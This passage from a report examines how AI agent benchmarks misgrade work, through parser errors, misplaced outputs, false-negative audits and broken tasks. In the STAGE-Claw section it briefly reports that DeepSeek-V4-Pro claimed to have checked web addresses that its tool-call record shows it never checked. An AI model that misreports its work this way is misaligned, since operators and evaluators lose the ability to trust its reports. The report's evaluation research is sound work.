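The tests print their results to a log, and a small program called the parser extracts the name and result of each test. The harness then looks up the tests that the task requires. SWE-bench used different parsers for different projects, with an average of 23 lines of code. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined the parsers in use at the time and found that they misread many logs.

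In one example, a Django log split a single test over two lines, with the test's name on the first and the description "Regression for #9362" followed by "ok" on the second. The original parser took the text before "ok" as the name, so it recorded a test called "Regression for #9362". When the text before "ok" doesn't have the form of a test name, the parser that Yu and colleagues wrote goes back line by line until it finds a line that does.

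The benchmark's lists of required tests contained the same mistakes, including 55 wrong entries in one Django task. A wrong name is harmless if the parser makes the same mistake in the list and in the log, because the two still match. But if a test is dropped altogether, a patch can break whatever that test checked and still pass.

Yu and colleagues corrected the lists and reran patches that had passed the original evaluation. They also used a language model to write more tests, and manually reviewed the cases where an agent's patch behaved differently from the human fix. They did this for two parts of the benchmark: SWE-bench Lite, and SWE-bench Verified, which contains tasks that professional developers had checked.

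| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with errors in the lists of required tests | 164 of 300 (54.7%) | 271 of 500 (54.2%) |
| Wrong patches exposed by the corrected parser and lists | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches exposed by the added tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong patches exposed by both changes together | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard entries whose rank changed, with both changes | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 11 of 45 (24.4%) |

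The rank changes come from both corrections together, so they do not measure the effect of the parser alone. The other rows show that in Lite, the combined total is only six higher than the total for the added tests, so the parser probably had little separate effect on the ranking. In Verified, the parser accounts for 77 of the 169 wrong patches that the added tests didn't expose.

The changes in rank were also small. No agent in Lite moved more than three places. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the agent devlo fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, which tied them. These leaderboards date from December 2024, so the figures are better evidence about the grading than about current agents.

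All of these errors are false positives. Yu and colleagues reran only patches that had already passed, so their study could not find correct patches that the parser had failed. The official source code shows how that could happen. For most projects, a required test that is missing from the parsed log counts as failed. If another message interrupts the line recording a test's success and the parser doesn't recognise the result, a correct fix fails. The Django parser has special patterns for three kinds of interruption that the developers had observed, and a comment describes this part as "very brittle". The number of correct patches that have failed this way is unknown.

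For some JavaScript projects, the harness instead counts a missing test as passed. The developers added a check that the tests had run, because otherwise the agent would have received full marks if the browser failed to start.

The published source code of the harness still has the weakness in the Django example. Its parser takes the test's name from the text before "ok" and, unlike Yu and colleagues' parser, does not go back to earlier lines, so it would still record a test called "Regression for #9362". The developers have improved other parts of the grading. The harness now records whether the test command failed, and if it did, rejects a log that reports no failed tests. Comments in the code indicate that an earlier version relied only on the log, but the change is undated and may have come before the study.

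Replacing the parser without also correcting the lists could make grading worse. The new parser would report the test's real name, but the list would still require "Regression for #9362", so the grader would probably reject a correct patch because of a test it had passed.

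## Right content in the wrong file or application

A bug fix is text in a file, so an agent that misplaces one has usually picked the wrong file, folder or branch. In office work, the operator often wants something other than a file, such as a calendar event or a reminder. An agent can write all the correct details in a file without creating the event or setting the reminder.

An agent can write an event correctly in an .ics file, the standard format for calendar events, without adding it to the user's calendar. According to ClawHub's *Calendar Generator*, an add-on that helps agents write these files, users can import them into Google Calendar and similar programs. Until someone imports the file, the calendar shows nothing at that time, colleagues can book something else, and no alert goes off.

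### How STAGE-Claw checks for an action

*STAGE-Claw* tests whether agents carry out such actions in real applications on a Mac, including Apple's Calendar, Notes and Reminders. It defines a task as five parts,

B = (q, E₀, G, R, V).

Here q is the prompt and E₀ is the starting environment, which consists of the available tools and their states. G specifies the acceptable final states, R is a scoring rubric, and V is the verifier, a program that checks the result. The agent is given only q and E₀. It succeeds if the run ends in one of the states in G, regardless of its closing message. It must also preserve relevant existing data, so an agent that deletes an old appointment to make room for a new one can fail.

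Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tasks from short hints. A second agent checked each task, partly by rebuilding the task's environment twice from a clean state and comparing snapshots of the tools. For files and calendar events, the snapshot is a hash, a short code that is computed from the data and changes when the data change. Each snapshot can miss some things, depending on how it works.

| Tool | What the snapshot records | What it can miss |
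|---|---|---|
| Files | Hashes of the paths and contents of all files in the task's folder | A file saved in another folder |
| Calendar | A hash of the events from today to 30 days ahead | Events outside those 30 days |
| Reminders | Names of the reminders | Due dates |
| Notes | Titles of the notes | The text of the notes |
| Email | Number of messages under the task's labels, including drafts and flagged messages | Recipients and text |

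A grader that relied on these snapshots alone could reject correct work and accept incomplete work. If the operator asks for a meeting in six weeks and the agent books it correctly, the calendar snapshot will not include it. An empty note with the right title will look complete even if the operator asked for a note with competitors' prices.

These gaps may not affect the published scores much. The snapshots mainly serve to confirm that an environment can be rebuilt, and each task has its own verifier, which may read more. The calendar query is still a weakness for anyone repeating the tests, because it starts from the current date. One task, Morning Command Center, is set on 4 May 2026. If somebody reran it in July without changing the computer's clock, the query would miss that morning's entries.

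### A good briefing and an empty calendar

The Competitor Radar task requires the agent to combine information about competitors, verify links to their products' features, write a briefing and schedule follow-up actions. In one run, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a high-quality briefing and correctly handled conflicting prices and a rumoured competitor in the source material. But it saved the calendar information to an .ics file and the notes to a Markdown file instead of creating events in Apple Calendar and an entry in Apple Notes, and the run did not pass.

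As in the web shop, the agent put the work in the wrong place and the grader checks only the required location, so the verdict is right that the work was not delivered where it should have been. An operator who relied on the calendar would have missed the follow-ups.

The run is good evidence that Qwen3.5-Plus can analyse competitors, and a plain fail hides that. But it is no evidence that the model can operate Apple Calendar, which is much of what STAGE-Claw is designed to test. The agent in the web shop had already shown that it could use Git, so moving its fix to main would have been a small step, whereas the step missing from this run was using the application itself.

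The agent may have decided that a file was enough. Or it may have tried to create the events, run into a permission error and saved the file as a fallback, in which case the result would reflect the computer's settings more than the model. *STAGE-Claw* concedes that scores may reflect permissions, the operating system's configuration and the software around the model. Only the transcript could show whether the agent chose the file or fell back on it.

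All of this assumes that the prompt asked for entries in the applications. In the paper's short description of the task, the agent has to "schedule appropriate follow-up actions", with no program named. If the prompt was as vague, an .ics file would be a defensible answer and the failing verdict would be a false negative. A false negative seems unlikely, because human annotators checked every task for clear instructions and most people who ask an assistant to schedule something expect to see it in their calendar.

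### What the 95.4% figure counts

The developers tested 11 models on 40 tasks in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that gives a model tools and a workspace. For each task, they used each model's first run with a correctly rebuilt environment and a completed evaluation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 60 points on 80% of the tasks, and MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest model, did so on 35%.

*STAGE-Claw* reports a "tool failure" in 95.4% of the runs that did not pass. It defines this as missing, incomplete or incorrectly routed writes to real tools such as the calendar, notes, reminders or email. Only the incorrectly routed writes are misplaced work, and the 95.4% figure doesn't separate them from the missing or incomplete ones.

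The category probably also includes runs that lack required writes and have no finished, correct result that someone could simply move. The paper describes two such runs. In Project Progress Broadcaster, GLM-5 read its input files but ran out of time before creating anything. In Citation Gap Finder, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched a citation to the wrong bibliography entry, claimed to have checked web addresses although its tool-call record contained no such check, and left out the required entries in Notes or Calendar.

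Most failing runs also had several faults. The shares of the seven failure categories add up to about 445%, so an average failing run had four or five of them. The output had an invalid format in 75.0% of these runs, and the agent had trouble with traps in the data or with reconciling its sources in 69.7%. An operator could not fix such a run just by importing a file. However, incorrect filenames count as an invalid format, so some misplaced files may not be in the tool category.

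The number of runs behind these percentages is uncertain too. The pass rates imply that 181 of the 440 runs scored 60 or less, but the seven percentages fit a total of 152 runs. The analysis may have used a different pass mark or left some runs out.

Some of the missing writes were probably failed attempts. Tools for application state and messages accounted for only 6.7% of calls, and every failed call to these tools ended in a tool runtime error. Researchers need a narrower category to estimate how often agents misplace good work. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) defines one for correct content in the wrong path, filename or cell range, but marks it as excluded.

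### Accepting a description instead of the action

*STAGE-Claw* tests how much the real applications matter with a second version of its tasks, in which the agent describes the changes in text instead of making them. Both models tested on this version scored higher on average: DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 59.78 to 66.71, and Qwen3.5-Plus from 59.74 to 64.57. The paper concludes that a benchmark that scores only output can overestimate agents, because it doesn't check whether they changed anything in the applications.

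The paper's own breakdown supports a narrower conclusion. It assigns causes to 23 of the 80 model-task pairs. In the table below, the counts and averages for the three named causes come from the paper. The totals and the row for the remaining pairs were calculated from the paper's figures by multiplication and subtraction, assuming each model's average covers all 40 tasks.

| Cause of the difference | Pairs | Average change | Total change |
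|---|---|---|---|
| Execution failure | 7 | +76.57 | +536 |
| Real-state gap | 13 | +14.05 | +183 |
| Other errors | 3 | −2.67 | −8 |
| No cause assigned | 57 | about −4.2 | about −240 |
| All pairs | 80 | +5.88 | +470 |

Execution failures and real-state gaps together gained 719 points, about three quarters of them from the seven execution failures. Without those seven pairs, the text version would have scored about 0.9 points per pair lower than the real one.

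A score on a 100-point scale can rise by 76.57 only if it starts at 23.43 or less, so these seven runs must have earned very little on average in the real applications. An agent that wrote a good briefing but saved the events in the wrong format would normally keep its points for the briefing, so the seven runs more likely stopped early or produced almost nothing. The 13 real-state gaps had smaller gains and look more like missing or misplaced entries. Spread over all 80 pairs, these 13 add about 2.3 points to the average.

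The agents also redid the tasks in a version where no calendar tool could crash, so the difference in scores reflects an easier task and chance as well as more lenient grading. The 57 pairs without an assigned cause lost about 240 points in total, more than the real-state gaps gained. Some of that loss may be ordinary variation between runs, and the text version may also have been harder in some respects. A cleaner test would grade each run twice, once by the state of the applications and once by the text the agent left behind.

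Most of the measured gain seems to come from runs that broke down, so it is poor evidence of how often agents do good work and leave it in the wrong place. The developers are still right that the real applications expose failures that a text version can't. An operator who needs a calendar entry gains nothing from an agent that breaks down while creating one.

### Why many benchmarks grade files

In some benchmarks, the agent is supposed to produce an .ics file. PinchBench, made by the software company Kilo Code, also tests models in OpenClaw. Kilo Code's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* describes the benchmark's calendar task as turning a request into a valid .ics file with the correct date, time, attendees and description. The agent must save the file in the workspace, where Python programs can check it. The calendar file from Competitor Radar might well have earned full marks under these rules.

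Agents' work on files is much easier to test at scale than their work in applications such as calendars and mailboxes. An evaluator can copy a folder, run the agent and delete everything afterwards, without sending anyone a real invitation. *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin et al., 2026) gave each run its own folder and used 32 parallel workers. STAGE-Claw ran its tasks one at a time because simultaneous runs could interfere with each other's calendars and mailboxes. At STAGE-Claw's reported average run times, 440 consecutive runs take about 65 hours, while 32 parallel workers could in principle finish them in a little over two. Each accepted STAGE-Claw task also cost about $35 to $40 to build. The time and expense help explain why the benchmark has only 40 tasks and why its main results rest on one run of each.

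Operators also often want files. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 281 tasks built from real OpenClaw sessions. In 96.8% of them, the instruction requires the agent to read, change, produce or return a concrete artifact. Programs then check the final workspace and the output of commands, for example to see whether a file exists and has the right content. When the operator asked for a report or a script, programs can check that file directly.

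However, the 96.8% does not measure how much of people's real work happens outside files. Lv and colleagues rejected tasks that depended on a private service unless they could build a stand-in for it, so work in calendars and mailboxes was probably harder to include in the benchmark than work on local files.

Grading files doesn't remove the problem of location either. In EvoClawBench, the agent has to save its output at the expected path, and a correct report under another name may earn nothing. Peng and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 scored 96.13% in the agent software nanobot and 18.63% in OpenClaw. The other four models scored between 56% and 91% in nanobot, yet all five scored between 18% and 20% in OpenClaw. Because the models differed so much in nanobot, their similar scores in OpenClaw suggest a common cause in the software. The researchers don't identify the cause, but it might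 be the way OpenClaw sets up the workspace, which they list among the differences between the two programs.

PinchBench's graders read the transcript as well as files, and in the first version they sometimes started before the transcript was complete. Kilo Code's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* acknowledges that this produced wrong scores without any warning.

A pass on PinchBench's calendar task shows that the agent understood the request and got the details right. A pass in STAGE-Claw also shows that the agent entered those details into a real application on a particular computer. A failure in STAGE-Claw may be due to the model, OpenClaw, a tool or a missing permission. An evaluator who ran the same request both ways could tell whether an agent had trouble with the content or the application. The two results should not be treated as equivalent. PinchBench's introduction lists "schedule the meeting"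 among the practical outcomes it tests, but an .ics file in a workspace does not show that the agent scheduled a meeting.

### Checking application records without live accounts

Simulated applications avoid some of this trade-off. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack because they considered tests on live services hard to reproduce and likely to cause irreversible errors. The evaluator copies each imitation's database before the run and compares the copy with the database afterwards. An agent that only writes an .ics file leaves the calendar's records unchanged, so it gets no credit for creating an event.

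Because restoring the database is easy, Li and colleagues could repeat each task five times in every condition, for 7,224 runs in total. An imitation can differ from the original, so the researchers compared theirs with recorded responses from real accounts and fixed 11 recurring types of bug. Their agents also worked only through typed commands, not through the applications' windows, so the tests can't show whether an agent could handle a permission dialog on a Mac.

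An evaluator can also choose which evidence to check for each task. For the Android tasks in *OS-Omni* (2026), the graders check saved event, reminder and note records for scheduling tasks, and files for document tasks. This seems the best default, because the grader checks the place where someone using the result would look.

An agent can enter the right content in the right application and still not save it. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of web pages such as menus and forms, checks only the state after a change is committed, and some tasks require the agent to click a button such as Save, Apply or Confirm to commit it. If an agent fills in every field of a new calendar event correctly but never clicks Save, the calendar stays empty, as it did in Competitor Radar.

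## Correct work scored as failure

An agent can do a task correctly and still be marked as failing because of a grading error. There are few direct measurements of how often this happens, because someone has to reread the failed runs and judge each one again, which is slow. Dong and colleagues made one in July 2026 for computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing.

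### An audit of 150 failed runs

Dong and colleagues studied 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, instead of running agents themselves. Each run included the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots for every step. 57 of the runs came from OSWorld and 93 from AgentRewardBench, a public collection of web agents' runs. The researchers selected runs by a fixed procedure that alternated between agents, and in OSWorld also between applications, so that no single agent or application dominated the sample.

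The annotators called a run a genuine failure if it did not satisfy the task and a human grader would also have rejected it. They called it an evaluator false negative if the outcome satisfied the task but the benchmark's checker rejected it. They called a task broken if nobody could have completed it as supplied, for example because a website no longer worked. They labeled a run unclear if its records were not enough to decide.

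Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs independently. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure, plus 30 on which they had agreed. The researchers used the human labels for these 104 runs, with a majority vote where the groups differed, and the models' shared label for the other 46.

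| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | False negatives | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts | Genuine failures | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 47 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 18 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 18 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 23 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 16 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% | 122 | 5 |

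Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. False negatives accounted for 10.7% of the verdicts and broken tasks for 4.7%.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for differences between annotators, which were large. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, Claude marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each marked 13.5%, and the other human group marked 20.2%. Those runs are harder to judge than average because they include every disagreement between the models. Even so, the audit is stronger evidence that wrong failure verdicts are fairly common than that their rate is close to 15%.

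The rows for single benchmarks are even weaker evidence. If one in ten of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 24 would contain no wrong ones about 8% of the time. Finding no wrong verdicts in WorkArena is encouraging for checks on database records, but it doesn't establish that such checks never reject good work.

When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, the number of false negatives the annotators detected fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude. An evaluator who audits failures from text logs alone will probably miss many that were actually correct.

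### Rejected alternatives and missed locations

In most of the 16 false negatives, the checker rejected a valid alternative. Dong and colleagues attribute the five false negatives in WebArena to string matching, in which a program compares the agent's answer with expected text. In one of these runs, the agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts about books, but the benchmark marked the run as a failure.

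The audit attributes the eight cases in OSWorld to valid solutions that the benchmark's state checkers missed, and gives no cause for the three in VisualWebArena. So 13 of the 16 cases are valid alternative solutions that graders rejected, and the audit describes none as correct work in a place the grader didn't read.

The two kinds of error can overlap on a desktop. Suppose a task asks for a change to a program's settings, which can be made in either of two configuration files. If the agent edits one file and the checker opens only the other, the checker rejects a valid alternative because it looks in the wrong place. Some of OSWorld's eight cases may be like this, but Dong and colleagues give no breakdown. The number of missed locations could be anywhere from none to 11, if the unexplained VisualWebArena cases are also counted as possible ones.

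The audit can't show how often agents misplace work either. If an agent saved a correct document in the wrong folder, the annotators would have called the run a genuine failure, because the outcome didn't satisfy the task. They sorted the 122 genuine failures by cause but had no category for good work in the wrong place. Misplaced work would most likely be among the 18 runs in which the agent violated the task's specification.

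### What wrong failures do to a score

Let p be the share of runs that passed, f the share of failed runs that were in fact correct, and q the share of passed runs that were in fact wrong. The corrected pass rate is

p* = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)f.

If 40% of an agent's runs pass with no false positives, and 10.7% of the failed runs are false negatives, the corrected pass rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.107, or about 46.4%. The audit's interval for false negatives, 6.7% to 16.6%, gives corrected rates from 44.0% to 50.0%. An evaluator who also removed the broken tasks from the total would get about 47.8%.

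This calculation assumes that q is zero, but the audit doesn't support that assumption because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures and so could not find false positives. With a pass rate of 40%, the two kinds of error would cancel out if about 16% of the passes were wrong. That is plausible, given how many wrong patches Yu and colleagues found among the passes on SWE-bench.

In *CoworkerBench*, a language model grades a saved snapshot of the agent's simulated workday, and all the errors found in reviewed runs were passes that should have been failures. Two human reviewers discussed the verdicts and agreed with each other on every check in 150 runs. They upheld all 77 failures but rejected 8 of the 73 passes, which lowers the pass rate from 48.7% to 43.3%. The reviewers had seen the model's verdicts before they reached agreement, which may have influenced them. Still, an evaluator who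 assumed that graders are always too strict would have adjusted this score in the wrong direction.

The 40% example also assumes that the audited failures are representative. More than a third of them come from OSWorld only because the researchers chose to take that many. A benchmark with a different mix of checkers would have a different rate.

The value of f should rise as agents improve. In a benchmark of 100 tasks where six have checkers that reject every correct solution, an agent that can solve half of each kind of task scores 47%, and 3 of its 53 failures, or about 6%, are false negatives. An agent that can solve everything scores 94%, and all of its failures are false negatives. If f were the same for every agent and q were zero, the correction would never change a ranking and would only shrink the gaps between agents, so that a lead of 10 points became one of about 8.9.

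The audit's web runs come from a collection published in 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. The 10.7% figure could therefore be too low for the strongest agents of late 2026 on an unrepaired benchmark.

### Broken tasks among the hardest ones

If this reasoning is right, the tasks that strong agents still fail should be defective unusually often. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* provides evidence that they are. Harbor is software for running many benchmarks in a common format. Its developers wanted a small set of tasks that were difficult for good reasons, so they had to separate the difficult tasks from the broken ones.

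The developers started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Three leading models attempted each task 18 times in total, using two harnesses per model, and the developers kept the 1,311 tasks with at most six successes. A language model then screened these for quality and left 307, which 14 human reviewers examined. The reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken rather than difficult. Since the automatic screening had already removed many suspicious tasks, the share of broken tasks among all the hard tasks may have been higher.

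"Broken" also covers tasks in which the grader did not reject correct work. In four tasks from GAIA2, which tests agents in a simulated environment that changes over time, the event that the grader was waiting for never happened. One agent worked for 270 steps and 36 hours and received only empty lists of notifications, so there was no correct work for a grader to overlook.

Correct work did fail on other tasks, two of which involve locations. FeatureBench asks agents to add features to software, and the tests for one of its tasks import the new code by a name and module path that the instruction doesn't mention. Fourteen runs, from five combinations of harness and model, produced byte-identical test output, with 53 tests failed and one passed. An agent that wrote a working feature under another path failed in the same way as the others, because the tests never reached its code.

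The other task comes from the software project Teleport. The agents had to implement a backoff mechanism, which makes a program wait before it tries again. All eleven capable agents did so as the specification required. The reference solution also added a test file, which was not in the repository the agents received. The verifier restores the project's test files before grading, but its command omitted the new one, so the test meant to check the agents' code was absent during grading.

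In other cases the grader found the work but applied an unstated rule. In a task about Ansible, a program for managing computers, most agents passed 162 of 168 tests and failed the other six because they required a dictionary format that the task description didn't mention. The grader for another task, about reading long documents, accepted "0.304" but rejected "30.4 percentage points".

When different agents fail in the same way, the evaluation may be defective. An evaluator can search for these failures before reading any transcripts, but models often make the same mistakes, so the Harbor developers inspected such cases by hand. In several of the document tasks, all 16 configurations gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key, and the agents were right.

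The collection remained difficult after its developers repaired or removed defective tasks. They used a language model to look for wrong verdicts in the recorded runs, fixed the tasks where they could, and ran the agents again. The best agent solved 28.0% of the 82 tasks in the final collection. This shows that many difficult tasks are sound, but it can't show how much the repairs raised scores, because the developers also removed tasks that became too easy.

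Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect the instructions, environments and graders of 34,285 tasks in 168 benchmarks. The model reported a major issue in 25.7% of all tasks, 14.1% of coding tasks and 20.6% of tasks that involve agents or tools.

These are the model's findings, and some are surely wrong. The best check on this kind of review comes from Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had independently proposed fixes for 21 defects. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had access to recorded runs and exactly identified 14 of them. It also flagged tasks that the maintainers had not. The researchers reviewed seven of those tasks by hand and judged about 73% of its findings there exactly right.

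When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The rise is consistent with broken tasks lowering scores, but removing any group of hard tasks raises an average, whether or not they are broken. It would be more convincing to compare this rise with the rise from removing equally hard tasks that the model had not flagged.

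Benchmarks can also be inconsistent about which input file the agent should use. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, whose instruction tells the agent to analyse `ecg_1000hz.csv`. The reference solution reads a different file, `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. The grader compares the agent's output with the reference solution's output, so an agent may fail for using the file named in its instruction.

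In another of the benchmark's tasks, the agent is instructed to list drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader searches the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet". The benchmark's creators confirmed both defects and ten others. Nine subject experts had helped review the tasks before publication, so careful human review evidently doesn't catch every mismatch between an instruction and its grader.

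### Why there is no rate for misplaced files

The Harbor developers also studied why agents fail. One of their labels, "Wrong Output Location", covers correct content in the wrong place, which matches misplaced work almost exactly. The study was large enough to have provided a useful rate for such failures, but the developers dropped the label before applying the others at scale.

The paper's main text and appendix give different figures for the study. The main text reports 200 human-labelled runs, 12 labels and 6,028 runs labelled by a language model, while the appendix reports 182 human-labelled runs, 18 candidate labels and 5,898 runs labelled by the model. The figures below come from the appendix, which has the counts for each label, although the rows of its final results table add up to 5,889 runs, not 5,898.

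Two panels of three people labelled the 182 failed runs separately. One panel never used "Wrong Output Location", and the other used it once. The developers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which the panels agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each panel used the label. The panels agreed on 181 of the 182 runs. But because one panel never used the label, the expected agreement was also 181/182, and kappa was zero. The developers required a kappa of at least 0.5, so they excluded the label.

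The panels used the label only once in 182 runs, so the kappa of zero doesn't show that they disagreed about what it meant. That single use suggests that the problem was rare in this sample, but one case is far too few to estimate how common it is. The thousands of remaining runs add no evidence, because the model that labelled them was not given this label as an option.

Some runs with misplaced files may have been labeled "Silent Deliverable", which is meant for runs in which the agent treated the task as finished without producing the required artifact. Under the label's definition, the annotator should apply it if the grader reported a missing file, but not if the agent produced the artifact anywhere. These instructions conflict when a correct report is saved under the wrong filename. The model applied the label to between 1.4% and 7.3% of runs, depending on the agent, or about 290 in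 all. Someone would have to reread those runs to find out whether any contained finished work.

"Wrong Target / Layer" sounds similar but mostly applies when an agent changes a part of the software that cannot affect the behaviour under test, such as a module the program no longer uses. Moving such a change to another folder would not usually make it work.

The two panels each used this label twice and agreed perfectly, so the appendix lists it as trustworthy. The language model also used it twice in the same sample, but its kappa of −0.01 against the human labels implies that it applied the label to two different runs. The final results therefore group it with five other labels under "Others" and give no separate rate for it.

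The panels had more trouble deciding when the grader was at fault. "Specification–Verification Mismatch" covers defensible work that fails because of a requirement missing from the instruction, such as a hard-coded path. One panel applied it to 16 of the 182 runs and the other to 34. The developers excluded this label too because agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.32. In this case the low agreement does reflect a real difference of opinion, and evaluators need more explicit criteria to settle such cases consistently.

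### When a missed location counts against the agent

*CoworkerBench* offers five such criteria. A failed check should count against the agent only if all of them hold:

- **Knowable:** the agent could have known what the check expected.
- **Achievable:** the agent could have done it in the environment as the task set it up.
- **Discriminating:** the check fails the behaviour it is meant to fail and passes what it should pass.
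- **Posed:** this particular run put the agent in the intended situation.
- **Decidable:** the saved snapshot contains enough evidence for a verdict.

The first three are properties of the task, so the developers can largely test for them in advance. Every check has to list where in the simulated company the agent could have learned what was expected. A reference run, in which the day's work is done correctly, has to pass every check. The developers also prepared 690 deliberately wrong runs, about seven per task, and each has to fail the checks written for it.

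These tests guard against false positives better than false negatives. The reference run shows that at least one good solution passes, but a different good solution might still fail, as happened in OSWorld. The developers therefore require each check to list what it accepts as well as what it rejects, and they asked people to review the checks. A separate quality-control team rated the checks fair in 501 of 562 ratings.

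People also did the same workdays themselves, and 79 times they said they had met a check that the grader had marked as failed. The researchers compared these claims with the records and found the grader right on 43, partly right on 30 and wrong on 2. The remaining 4 checks were unfair to someone following the instructions. In some of the partly right cases, the AI assistant had only drafted a message, but the person thought it had been sent. Nobody had received the message, so it was fair to count the check as failed.

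The same criteria can settle a dispute about an output path. Suppose the operator of the web shop asks an agent for a list of orders affected by the checkout bug. The agent saves a correct list as `affected.csv` in the project's top folder. The grader opens only `reports/affected.csv`, finds nothing and fails the run. Whether that failure should count depends on what the agent could have learned about the required path.

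| Condition | Path stated in the request | Path implied by the project | Path hidden in the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowable | Yes | Yes, if the agent could read the files that show the convention | No |
| Achievable | Yes, if the agent could write to the folder | Yes, if the agent could write to the folder | Only by guessing |
| Discriminating | Yes, if the agent and grader start from the same folder | Only if no other place fits equally well | No, because it rejects lists that meet the request |
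| Posed | Yes, if the full request reached the agent | Yes, if those files were present in this run | Yes |
| Decidable | Yes, if the snapshot includes the folder | Yes, if the snapshot includes the folder | Yes, if the snapshot includes the folder |
| Should the failure count? | Yes | Usually | No |

If the request names the path and the agent saves the list elsewhere, the agent has made a mistake, even though the list is correct. But a path such as `reports/affected.csv` is relative, so its meaning depends on the folder from which the agent starts. If the harness starts the agent in a worktree and the grader looks in the main folder, an agent can follow the request exactly and fail. The check then doesn't distinguish correct work from incorrect work, and the evaluator should fix the harness rather than blame the agent.

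An implied path requires more judgment. An operator might ask the agent to put the list with the other reports, in a project that has a `reports` folder where every file is named after its subject. A careful agent would find the folder and follow the pattern. The Harbor developers accept such requirements because their rule lets a test check anything stated in the instruction or implied by the environment. Similarly, a request to schedule a meeting implies adding it to the calendar, so an .ics file alone is a poor answer.

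But evaluators who already know the right path may find it more obvious than it is. They could give the same materials to a few competent people and see where they save the file. If several capable people or agents choose the same alternative location, the convention probably isn't as clear as the evaluator thought. In CoworkerBench, professionals explained why they had missed 286 checks, and said that they would, or probably would, have met 204 of them in their own jobs. That supports most of the checks, but they did not say the same of the other 82.

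If a check requires a file at a path the agent was never given, the failure shouldn't count, even when the file is clearly missing from that path. FeatureBench's undisclosed module path is an example. Such a check may even favour agents that are no better at the task, because a model that saw the benchmark during training could know the path. The evaluator can state the path, accept the file anywhere (perhaps by using a judge with tools to find it), or leave the run unscored.

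An evaluator could discard inconvenient failures by leaving those runs unscored. For this reason, SWE-bench counts failures caused by broken machines in the score. CoworkerBench limits the risk by testing what it can before a task is used and applying the same rules to every agent's runs. In the main evaluation, 53 of 6,000 runs never received a grade, so the policy removed little evidence.

Operators may forget to say where they want something, and it is reasonable to test whether an agent can work it out, but the agent needs some way to find the answer, such as earlier reports, a written convention or a colleague it can ask. If the web shop's operator has a location in mind and leaves no trace of it, the operator still doesn't have the list where it is needed. The remedy is a clearer request, and the agent should not lose points because the request was unclear.

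## Work that passes one check and fails at the next stage

A check can also pass unfinished work. This can happen when the checker looks at a place where the work appears finished, but the operator depends on another place where it isn't. Software projects have many chances for this error, because a change goes through several checks and people tend to assume that passing one means it will pass the rest.

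### From the agent's folder to the live shop

Suppose the web shop's agent fixes the checkout page and moves part of the logic into a new helper file. It runs the tests in its own folder and they pass. The tests use whatever is on the agent's machine, including files Git isn't tracking, packages the agent installed and settings from an earlier session. If the agent commits the checkout page but accidentally leaves out the helper file, the tests keep passing because the helper is still in the folder.

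Many projects use continuous integration (CI), a pipeline of automated checks that runs each time someone pushes a change. When the agent pushes its branch, the pipeline copies the commit to a clean machine that has no helper file, and the checkout page fails to load. *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026) lists other sources of failure outside the source code, such as build scripts, environment variables and the pipeline's own configuration. Most pipelines also run checks that the agent may not have run, such as a linter, which enforces rules about style and common mistakes. According to *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), all of these checks should pass by the time of the merge, so a style error as small as a wrong quotation mark can delay a working fix.

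A pipeline can fail for reasons unrelated to the change it is testing. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) examined failures that developers had judged unrelated to their own work. Sometimes a new version of a library had broken the build. In 74 of 371 cases, developers made that judgment because they saw no connection between the failing tests and what they had changed.

If the agent adds the helper file and the pipeline passes, a maintainer, who helps decide what goes into the project, then reads the change and can notice things the tests don't cover. For example, a colleague may have already fixed the bug, or the shop may be about to abolish discount codes. Ehsani and colleagues found that maintainers often ask for small, focused pull requests and discourage ones that mix a real change with unrelated edits. But review can't replace the pipeline, because a maintainer who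 only reads the changed lines doesn't run the code.

Merging then creates a combination that possibly nobody has tested. If a colleague renamed a function on main after the pipeline ran, the fix and the rename may each work alone but crash together. Git reports a conflict only when the edits touch the same or neighbouring lines. Once the fix is live, customers will type things into the discount field that no test covered.

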